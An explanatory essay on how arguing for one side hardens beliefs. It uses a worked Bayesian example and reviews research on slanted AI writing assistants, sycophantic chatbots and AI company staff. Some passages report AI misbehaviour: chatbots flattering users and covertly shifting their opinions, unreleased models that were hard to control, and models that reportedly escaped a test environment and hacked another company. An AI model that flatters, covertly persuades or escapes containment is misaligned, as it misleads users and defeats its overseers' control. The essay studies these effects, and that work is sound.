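The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. At 60%, Mara's odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. According to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply these odds by how many times more likely her new evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong.

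Suppose Mara looks only for supporting reasons and finds five. Each seems fairly good, so she counts each as doubling the odds. Her starting odds of 1.5 become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48, a probability of 48/49, or about 98%.

But Mara is imaginative and was looking for reasons, so she would probably have found five even if her forecast were wrong. Say the chance of finding five was 0.9 if the forecast is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. Finding them is then only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Her odds should rise from 1.5 to about 1.69, and her probability from 60% to about 63%.

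| Chance of finding five reasons if the forecast is wrong | How sure Mara should be after finding them |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (the same as if it is right) | 60% |
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.03 | 98% |

She should be 98% sure only if she could hardly ever think of five reasons for a wrong forecast, and few speechwriters are like that.

This calculation uses only the number of reasons, but their content matters too. Mara could have written that buses are safer than walking whether or not 300 people would use them. If she remembers that the taxi firm takes 200 people home from the hospital every night, that fact deserves more weight, even though she went looking for it, because it would be much less likely if the forecast were wrong. Reasons can also overlap. The nurses, the taxi bills and the hospital's letter of support may all reflect the late shift, in which case counting each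 as a separate doubling counts the late shift three times.

The one-sided search did Mara no harm in itself, and she was justified in becoming slightly surer. But she also has to be willing to become less sure when a search fails. If she had failed to find five reasons, she should have multiplied her odds by 0.1 / 0.2, which would have taken her to about 43%. Before she began, the overall chance of finding five was 86%. An 86% chance of ending at 63% and a 14% chance of ending at 43% average to 60%, where she started. If Mara always comes out of such searches surer, whatever she finds, she isn't allowing for how she searched. The weighted average used earlier for her rating has the same fault, because it weights each thought without regard to how she came by it.

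### Is it reasonable to be harder on the other side's evidence?

Kelly was writing about people who move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence on the death penalty. He thought this effect was well confirmed. Later research makes that doubtful, but whether moving apart would be reasonable doesn't depend on how often it happens.

It would be plainly unreasonable for Mara to grow surer by arguing that since her forecast is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and she can ignore it. Kelly calls this dogmatism, following a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If two equally reliable planners disagreed about the night service, a dogmatist with no prior view would believe whichever one she happened to visit first and dismiss the other, but the order of her visits shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

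According to Kelly, though, most people in the experiments give more attention to evidence against their view than to the rest, and so find more of its faults. Suppose Mara distrusts the union's memo, goes through it line by line, and discovers that the union counted passengers during the school holidays. She would have missed this had she liked the conclusion. The flaw is still real, and it is as good a reason to discount the memo as if a supporter of the union had found it. Kelly compares this to science, where researchers work much harder on results that don't fit the accepted theory than on results that do. He thinks how long to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, which can depend on things like whether you have a plane to catch.

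It can be reasonable for Mara to become more resistant because she has found real flaws in the other side's case. But she thinks up many alternative explanations for evidence against her view and few for evidence in its favour, so after a few years the considerations she knows about are a skewed sample.

Kelly argues that people who know about this should be less confident in the beliefs that benefited from it, while people who don't know may be reasonable in believing what their evidence supports. He imagines that your only source of information about a man named Leopold is a friend who passes on only the bad news. You can't be blamed for thinking badly of Leopold, but once you learn that your friend has been leaving out the good news, you have to adjust your opinion.

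Mara is both the friend and the listener. Kelly admits that intuitions are less firm when the filter is inside the person, partly because people then help skew their own evidence. Someone who has agreed to write a speech for one side can't plead ignorance, since she knows she was collecting reasons for that side. For a person in her position, Kelly's paper supports the correction from 98% to 63%, though it is often grouped with the defences of polarization.

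Suppose Tom first supported night buses because his friends did, and now has a dozen better reasons. By Kelly's reasoning, Tom would be too quick to conclude that only his present reasons matter, because if he hadn't been a supporter all along, he might not have those reasons, or might have more on the other side.

### Can the same evidence rightly push people apart?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, defend some polarization by showing that two people can reason perfectly from the same evidence and still move in opposite directions if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Their argument does not depend on how people search. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones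 is, so Alice becomes surer that Smith is the better player and Bob becomes surer that Jones is.

Their account of the death penalty experiment is more surprising. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She and Bob both assume that studies reach the right answer nine times in ten when the experts are right, but only half the time when the experts are wrong, because researchers' own opinions then bias the results. Two studies come out with opposite results. That would happen 18% of the time if the experts were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong, so the conflict suggests that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, she should go from 80% to about 88% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Bob, whose opinions are the reverse of hers, should go from 20% to about 12%.

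Jern and colleagues tried random probabilities in the types of model that allow people's beliefs to move apart, and the simulated people's beliefs did so in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. To test whether real people behave this way, they recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants said which class a patient's disease probably belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again. For some of them, one test pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The sensible response was to dismiss the result pointing to the rare disease and become surer of the likelier class.

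When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of these participants became surer, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests gave no reason to favour either class. Without that question, participants were again more likely than the control group to become surer, but the most common response was to become less sure (40%). Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", which seems fair, since some people became surer when they should have but many did not.

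None of this helps Mara much. She picked all her own reasons, whereas Alice and Bob had no say in which studies they saw. Jern and colleagues set aside an earlier study in which participants chose their own arguments. The people in their models also can't know beforehand which way they will move. If the two studies had agreed, Alice's confidence would on average have dropped to about 75%, and she had to allow for that possibility. Mara, however, can guess before she starts writing that the speech will leave her keener.

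### Can every step be reasonable and the destination wrong?

Dorst (2023) starts from this point in *Rational Polarization*. On the standard Bayesian view, you can't rationally expect your future rational self to be surer than you are now. If you did, you should already be surer. Mara's 63% and 43% fit this rule because they average 60% when weighted by their probabilities. Yet people can often predict how their opinions will move, for instance when they choose a university or a newspaper. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most rational accounts of polarization fail to explain these predictable changes.

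Dorst objects to Kelly on the same grounds. Kelly's defence only works for people who don't realise they are selective. If you know you are fishing with a big net, a haul of big fish shouldn't surprise you. But plenty of people know they are selective. Scientists and philosophers openly pick a hypothesis and defend it, and Dorst doesn't think they are all irrational.

Dorst's own defence relies on ambiguous evidence, evidence that leaves you unsure how confident you should be. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a word puzzle with missing letters has a solution (heads) or not (tails), and Haley has seven seconds to find one. If she finds a word, she knows the puzzle has a solution. If she doesn't, she may be right to suspect there is none, or she may be overlooking something obvious. In his model, a solvable puzzle looks slightly more word-like, and Haley should respond to this even though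 she can't be certain she has noticed it.

| What happens | Chance | Haley's confidence in a solution (standard model) | Haley's confidence in a solution (Dorst's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst's version is never further from the truth than the standard one and is closer in one case, so Haley should prefer it. But she can predict that it will raise her average confidence from 50% to 58%, because she moves a long way towards yes when the answer is yes and only a little towards no when it is no.

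Dorst tested this on people. Half saw puzzles that had a solution if the coin landed heads, and half saw puzzles that had one if it landed tails. Afterwards the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7% and the second's was 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which could give strong or weak evidence but left little doubt about how to interpret it. Their average confidence diverged much less.

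If Haley does hundreds of puzzles, she will go from thinking it 50% likely that more than half the coins will land heads to being almost certain of it. Dorst proves that she can foresee this and should still expect each step to make her more accurate. The proof requires her to forget each puzzle's letters but keep the verdict she reached. He applies the same structure to people who search for flaws in studies they disagree with. If they find a flaw, they know the study is unsound, but if they don't, they can't tell whether it is sound or they missed something.

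The argument is ingenious and would excuse a good deal of what Mara does, but there are problems with applying it to her speech. When Haley completes a word, she has clear proof that the puzzle has a solution. Mara has nothing that clear, because thinking of a reason proves only that she could think of one. Whether the reason is good may be as ambiguous as anything else, especially to Mara, who needs it for page three.

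Haley knew from the start that about half the coins would land heads, and that she would end up believing otherwise. Kelly would tell her to lower her confidence once she has finished. Dorst says she has no rational way to do so, because she doesn't know which coins she is too confident about, and lowering her confidence in any particular one looks to her like a loss of accuracy. This seems to me the weakest point in the defence, at least as advice, because somebody who hadn't done a single puzzle could correctly tell her that about half the coins landed heads. Dorst accepts that if you were choosing a policy for your whole life, you would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides evenly. He also says he has shown only that real polarization might be rational.

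There is still reason to be careful when judging other people. If Mara ends up much too sure, that doesn't mean she was careless or dishonest at any point.

### Is reasoning meant for arguing with other people?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a different answer in 2011. Their argumentative theory of reasoning holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' arguments, and that using it to work out the truth alone is only a by-product. If so, an advocate who collects reasons for one side is doing her half of the work. Her opponent will collect the rest and tell her which objections need an answer, so she doesn't have to guess.

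The theory predicts that people who reason alone will find support for what they already think and become too sure of it, while people who disagree and talk it through will correct each other. Several findings fit this prediction. Koriat's students needed no prompting to think of supporting reasons. Dorst cites Mercier and Sperber, among others, for evidence that people are better at spotting flaws in arguments against their beliefs than in arguments for them, a skill suited to checking the other side. In the experiments on divided groups, the gap between the two sides shrank, whereas like-minded groups tended to become more extreme.

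The debating competitions fit the theory less well, because debaters still leaned towards their assigned side after hearing the opposing case. Mercier and Sperber could reply that debaters want to win, and that argument corrects people only when they care about the right answer. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The claim about evolution is even harder to test, since people might look for arguments on only one side simply because it takes less effort.

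The practical point doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. A lawyer who prepares a strong defence hasn't learned that the client is innocent. Likewise, if Mara is 90% sure before the union has said anything, she is treating her own arguments as if they were the only ones.

### What would Mara have to know about her own search?

Mara is justified in growing surer if she has found something she hadn't already counted and would have been less likely to find it if she were wrong. She can check whether it is new by writing down her reasons, along with her 60% confidence, before she starts on the speech.

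The second is harder, because nobody can look up the chance of finding five reasons for a false forecast. But she can ask what a colleague of similar ability would have written if the manager had given him the opposite speech. If he would have filled his pages just as easily with reasons why the buses will run empty, her own full pages are almost no evidence for the forecast.

She can also search for objections to her forecast. Suppose she would find a serious one with probability 0.2 if the forecast is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. If she searches thoroughly and finds none, her odds rise from 1.69 to 4.5, and she can be about 82% sure. If she finds one, she should drop to about 33%. The search can change her confidence much more than the five reasons did, because its result depends much more on whether she is right. This only works if the search is thorough, and somebody from the drivers'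 union will probably search harder than she will.

Mara may not be a good judge of how biased her search was, since she is judging it with the same mind that did the searching. Kelly advises assuming that you are no exception unless you have some special reason to think you are. A record of past forecasts could provide one. But if she felt 90% sure after each of her last fifty speeches, and thirty of those forecasts came true, then her next 90% forecast has about a 60% chance of coming true, which is what she thought before she started writing.

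## What happens when an AI assistant supplies or praises the arguments?

Mara might type a few lines of her speech and let a language model, a program that generates text, suggest the rest, or she could describe the plan to a chatbot and ask for an opinion. AI-assisted writing is already widespread in politics, law and industry, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). People tend to find arguments they made themselves more convincing than arguments they received, and a speech written with a model's suggestions contains both.

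### What if the writing assistant takes sides?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested text whenever they stopped typing, and they could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue in favor of social media with about half of these people and against it with the rest.

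People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Convenience can't fully explain these effects, because people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

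*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and a team that included several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the people given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided.

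The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked people for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see whose views changed. People who wrote with the biased assistant shifted towards its side, and the control group didn't.

Some people in the second experiment learned before writing that the suggestions were biased, and others learned it right afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because most people hadn't noticed the bias on their own. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Perhaps a warning makes people distrust the assistant, but a reason they have already worked into an essay no longer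 feels like the assistant's. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have worn off within days.

### Is it more than reading the same arguments?

In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had a third group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list and then write unaided. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the content of the arguments can't fully explain the suggestions' effect.

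Writing with the assistant may have a larger effect than reading a list of arguments because people take part in making the argument. But the extra effect could also come from timing. People read the list once, before they start writing, and may forget half of it, while the assistant's suggestions appear each time they pause to decide what to say next.

Dolan reports that the shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of people with an assistant who accepted none of its suggested words. This suggests that seeing the suggestions can be enough to cause it. But these people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided writers from the start.

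### Did people who already agreed become more extreme?

As in the debating competitions, the averages can't show whether supporters hardened, because opponents softening would move them in the same direction. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's starting views, so its data could be used to separate supporters from opponents, but the overall shift combines the two groups.

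Jakesch and colleagues compared people who agreed with their assistant to those who didn't, but only roughly. They worried that asking for an opinion beforehand would commit people to it, so they waited until the end to ask what people had thought before writing. By then, the assistant had shifted the answers by about a seventh of a standard deviation.

Subject to that caution, people who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. Only 10% of them noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An assistant that favours night buses would therefore look fair to Mara, and she would probably use more of its text than a sceptic would. These results don't show how far her view would move, or whether she would be harder to persuade afterwards.

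An assistant can also write something milder than what the writer believes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among unaided writers. If an assistant makes Mara's draft more balanced, she may never make the one-sided case that is supposed to harden her view.

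### Does a chatbot that agrees with you make you more extreme?

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

How much an AI assistant agrees with a user depends on how the user phrases the message. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found almost no sycophancy in responses to questions. When users stated the same claim instead of asking about it, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and it rose further the more certain they sounded. So Mara will get more agreement if she writes "I'm convinced that night buses will work" than if she asks whether they will. People who already hold a view are presumably more likely to write the first kind of message.

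Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether sycophantic chatbots harden political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, one instructed to question it, or one given no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation.

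The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI assistant can harden a view people already hold, because the affirming chatbots took each person's own side instead of one the experimenters had picked. The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the third experiment, some of the affirming chatbots gave people one-sided facts and others offered only validation. The facts accounted for the rise in extremity and certainty, while the validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. If Mara's chatbot calls her plan thoughtful, she'll probably enjoy the chat, but a list of cities where night buses succeeded is more likely to change her rating.

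### Why did ordinary chatbots have the opposite effect?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared using a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as usual with using no chatbot, since few people instruct a chatbot to affirm them. The study gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT, and another was told to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

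| Compared with no chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its points that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned opposite ways | Shrank by 0.22 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Certainty about the final choice | Rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations | Rose by more |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

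The toy calculation makes the result less surprising. Mara's view softened when five of her eight thoughts were favourable, and 62% is almost exactly five out of eight. A chatbot can agree with her most of the time and still raise more objections than she would have thought of. It may be less one-sided than she is, since 69% of the thoughts that Gladding's participants listed by themselves agreed with their view. They were thinking about international issues, though, so the comparison is loose. The calculation fits the other chatbot less well, because six favourable thoughts out of eight should have made choices more extreme, but 77% didn't.

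Certainty in the table means how sure people were of their final choice, even if it differed from their first leaning. Someone who leaned towards keeping the $3, but sent half of it after the chat and felt sure about that, counts as more certain. The ordinary chatbot didn't make people detectably surer that their first leaning was right. It did make their answers more accurate on problems with a correct answer, so some of the extra certainty was justified.

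The more sycophantic chatbot is more worrying than the ordinary one. People who used it made about the same choices as they would have without a chatbot, but were more confident in them. They were also more confident than people who used the ordinary chatbot, although their accuracy seems to have improved less.

These results conflict only partly with those of Rathje and colleagues. Neither study suggests that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme, since Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes. The studies differ on chatbots instructed to be supportive, which polarized political attitudes but not choices in the 30 tasks. One possible reason is that a chatbot can tell people more that they didn't know about dividing a budget in a puzzle, on which few have a settled view, than about gun control, on which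 most have heard the main arguments.

Agreement can also affect personal disputes. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It also made them more convinced that they were right, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison AI was set up to be the opposite of sycophantic. Its criticism may have lowered people's conviction as much as the agreement raised it. The Decoder reports that telling people the response came from an AI didn't protect them. Warnings also failed in the writing experiments.

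### Is it ownership, ease or ordinary persuasion?

Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, favours an explanation based on something like ownership. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), he says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and feels more like expressing his own thoughts with some help. If Mara mistakes a suggestion for her own idea, she has no reason to correct for its source. This fits the finding that suggestions had a stronger effect than a list. It doesn't explain why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, unless they absorbed the ideas and put them in their own words.

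Getting arguments quickly from an assistant could also make a user more confident, because people trust arguments more when they come to mind quickly. None of these experiments varied how easily the arguments came, so this is a guess. Speed would certainly be a poor reason for Mara to become more confident, since a language model can produce five reasons for a forecast of either 300 passengers or 30 in seconds.

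Much of what happens is probably ordinary persuasion by the AI. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz chatted with a persuader who argued for one of two answers. They chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9% of the time when it was a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. Models also argue without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated everyday conversations with five models and found persuasive techniques, mostly appeals to logic, in all but three of 7,657 responses. They did not measure the responses' effect on people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely between studies, possibly depending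 on the subject and how interactive the exchange is.

Williams-Ceci names three other possibilities: dissonance, self-perception, and "biased scanning", in which one side's arguments become easier to recall. The first two don't explain hardening well in people who have agreed with the assistant's position for years, so the most likely cause in someone like Tom is the supply of one-sided arguments. The experiment that separated facts from praise supports this, as does Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the share of supporting points was a better predictor than flattery of how choices changed.

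An assistant's agreement may still help harden a view indirectly. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic with an assistant that argued for or against it. They rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion. These ratings measure impressions of the assistant, but someone who trusts an assistant more will probably check its facts less.

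### What about people who use assistants at work?

Most people in these experiments were recruited online for a short task. Those in the first writing experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. They had no expert knowledge to protect them, and nobody would hold them to what they wrote. Mara knows the bus network, will read her draft several times and has to answer questions about it in public. Her expertise might help her spot a bad argument. But public commitment tends to make a view harder to change, and none of these studies tested public commitment in people using an assistant.

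A member of staff who types "write the case for a night service" would also know about the slant, because she asked for it. In the writing experiments, the researchers hid the instructions that made the assistant one-sided. Knowing about the slant ought to make it easier to allow for, although the failed warnings are a reason for doubt.

The form of the help may also matter. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Their text moved towards the AI's mainly in an analytical task, where the AI gave a complete answer, and much less in a creative task, where it gave only a scaffold. Because the tasks differed too, the study can't show whether the type of task or the form of the help made the difference. It also measured wording, not opinions. Still, many professionals ask AI for a complete first draft of an analytical memo, which resembles the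 condition where the text moved most.

Nobody knows what happens after months of using an assistant this way. Claude's advantage over human persuaders faded over repeated interactions, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. But someone who prepares every speech with the same assistant may meet the same arguments dozens of times, which might harden their view.

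Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. If Mara did the same, her notes would also include the shortage of drivers, which an assistant is likely to leave out if she asks it only for the case in favour. None of these experiments tested whether rereading such notes would keep her at +1.

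## Are AI company staff who defend release and scaling decisions hardening their own views?

People at AI companies often do what Mara did. They write memos arguing for a model's release, posts announcing it and answers to its critics. They also defend scaling, which means training larger and more capable models. No published study seems to have tested whether this work hardens their views. The nearest thing is an anonymous survey of staff at six leading companies by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees and has promised a report. The survey asks what concerns staff have and what stops them from raising those concerns, so it won't show whether anyone has become more certain of their views. Any answer has to draw on experiments with students and online participants, and on what staff have said in letters and to reporters.

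### Do staff agree with the decisions they defend?

The research on arguing for one's own side applies to AI staff only if they already lean towards the decision they defend. Few sources test whether they do, though it is easy to assume so because people choose where they work.

The largest record of staff opinion is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July. One copy has 1,171 signatures, and Fortune (2026) later put the number above 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask for a slowdown, although some headlines said it did. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act.

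Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies welcomed it. An employee could therefore sign it and still defend the next release without contradicting herself. This fits the idea that many staff support their company's present course and worry about where it leads. But the signatories were self-selected, and signing didn't require them to take a position on any particular release.

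A later report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), is harder to reconcile with the premise. It cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their newest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who take their fears to a reporter aren't a random sample. The doubts also concern unreleased models, so the same people may be happy with those already on sale. But an employee who had to defend releasing a model she thought unsafe would be arguing against her own view, so most of the research on hardening wouldn't apply to her.

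Surveys don't settle the matter either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in general, not company staff specifically. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt risky. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do. An agency's survey is weak evidence about the staff of any particular company. But if even half that 82% have kept quiet, AI company staff have more concerns than they voice in meetings, and someone who tries out her arguments there may mistake silence for agreement.

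So partial agreement is probably common, at least for models already on the market, but nobody knows how common it is among the people who write the defences.

### One employee, three pieces of writing

Suppose Ruth works at an AI company and is 65% in favour of releasing its new model, or 65 on the scale that Ines and Jonas used. She thinks the model will be useful to many people, but two weeks of safety testing seems short to her. Her certainty is 4 out of 7.

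Ruth's manager first asks her for an internal memo making the case for release. Some of her readers will be sceptical, and they matter to the company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies are scared that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. So Ruth will have to work at her arguments. Briñol and colleagues found that people arguing for their own side persuaded themselves more when they were trying to convince someone else than when they were trying to convince themselves, so her rating should rise.

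That prediction deserves little confidence. Briñol and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't argue, and in Blumenau's survey, spending a minute writing reasons didn't change people's positions. Ruth will spend a day on her memo, which may have more effect. If it shifted her view by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as much as slanted writing assistants shifted their users' views, her rating would rise from 65 to 69, given a standard deviation of 20 among colleagues' ratings. Her certainty may not change. Koriat's students didn't become more confident after writing down a supporting reason, presumably because they had already taken it into account. Ruth has been discussing this release for weeks, so she may have already considered her reasons too.

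Next, the company publishes a post under Ruth's name. This time her resistance to opposing messages is the measure most likely to change, since Gopinath and Nyer found that public commitment increases such resistance. We can have moderate confidence that it will increase, but very little in any estimate of how much. Her rating may not change, because Kiesler and Sakumura's students read out a statement they agreed with and their attitudes stayed the same. But a company is unlikely to publish a post that is only 65% in favour of its own product. If the post goes further than Ruth does, her rating may follow it, particularly if she finds the stronger position acceptable. Some of her new resistance may also be for show, which only an anonymous answer would reveal.

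Then an outside researcher writes that two weeks of testing can't rule out serious misuse, and Ruth replies. Her certainty should rise this time, because Blankenship and colleagues' students were surer when they believed they had refuted strong arguments rather than weak ones. If Ruth thinks she has beaten a good critic, her certainty might go from 4 to 5 while her rating stays at 69. We can be moderately confident in this prediction if she does think so. She may not, because she will hear from the critic again, whereas the students got fake scores telling them how well they had done.

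If the exchange goes badly, she may soften her view, as people who had little confidence in their own advocacy tended to do. She also half agrees with the critic about the testing. If the reply makes her surer of that problem too, she could become easier to persuade, just as people with mixed attitudes did when they felt more certain.

If a staff poll's only question were "Should we release it?", Ruth would answer yes both before the memo and after the reply, however much had changed in between.

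### How does an AI company differ from a laboratory?

Ruth knows much more about her subject than a psychology student knows about a thermostat rule. Most of the reasons in her memo were already part of her 65, so writing it can shift her view less. Tesser and Cowan's students became more extreme on average only when they had few facts about the person they were judging. But Ruth's expertise also makes reasons easy to find, so a full page of them is weak evidence about whether the release is wise.

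Ruth also has well-informed critics, including some of her colleagues. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee responded in a group chat that this was what "we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). If Ruth's colleagues talk like this around her, she will hear better objections than any experimenter would give her, and groups that start out divided tend to move closer together. But social status may push in the opposite direction. Qureshi, writing up a podcast interview, describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. If social comparison drives group polarization, a label like that discourages people from being the most worried person on the team.

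Ruth's values also conflict, because she wants people to have a useful tool but doesn't want to help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Thinking freely about such a conflict tends to soften a view, but writing a memo about the benefits may keep her from thinking about the hospital. She may also believe that a less careful competitor will release a similar model next month. That belief can turn almost any safety worry into a reason to go ahead, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it seems to matter that careful people get there first.

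High stakes don't necessarily make people more even-handed. In the debating competitions, debaters' beliefs still leaned towards their assigned side when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Stakes also matter after the release. If somebody uses the model to attack a hospital, Ruth may feel responsible, and Scher and Cooper's research suggests that she would then be tempted to decide the damage wasn't so bad.

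Perhaps the biggest difference is that most experiments on advocacy take less than an hour, while Ruth will defend the release for months. By her tenth meeting, she may have dropped the sentence about two weeks of testing because it slows the presentation down, much as the students Downing and colleagues studied seemed to simplify their answers. The effect of repetition could keep building, level off after a week, or fade as she gets bored with her presentation. No experiment has followed advocates for long enough to show which happens.

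These differences suggest that Ruth's rating will move less than a student's would, because she has already thought about the subject, but that her certainty and resistance may move more, because she keeps repeating the case under her own name. This is a guess from indirect evidence, made with moderate confidence at best.

### What else could make staff sound surer?

Suppose ten people at Ruth's company work on releases. Five rate their support for releasing the new model at 80 out of 100 and five rate it at 50, for an average of 65. Three of the doubters then resign. The remaining seven average 71, so the team sounds keener on the release even though nobody has changed their mind.

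Departures like these do happen. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) had left. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions several more resignations by safety staff at major companies in the months before September.

Hiring can have a similar effect. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because he was worried about how much power they were gathering, according to Common Dreams. His refusal kept a critic out of those companies. Views on risk also vary by profession. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, from 1 (strongly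 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A company that hired mostly engineers would probably sound less worried than one that hired mostly safety researchers. But hiring explains why staff favour releases in the first place more easily than why they grow surer, because it would make them surer over time only if each year's recruits were keener than the last.

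Staff also see test results that outsiders don't. If the tests go well, staff are right to become more confident, and an outsider could easily mistake this for self-persuasion. In 2026, however, inside information often seems to have made people less confident. Mills's sources, who know more than the public does, describe unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

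The public facts also change. Each release that causes no visible harm is some reason to worry less about the next one. In July, OpenAI gave people a reason to worry more when it disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Irish Times reports that employees at several companies met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was advancing too fast. The commentator Andrew Curran says the mood changed in June because of what staff were seeing in internal tests, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that he was relying on personal experience.

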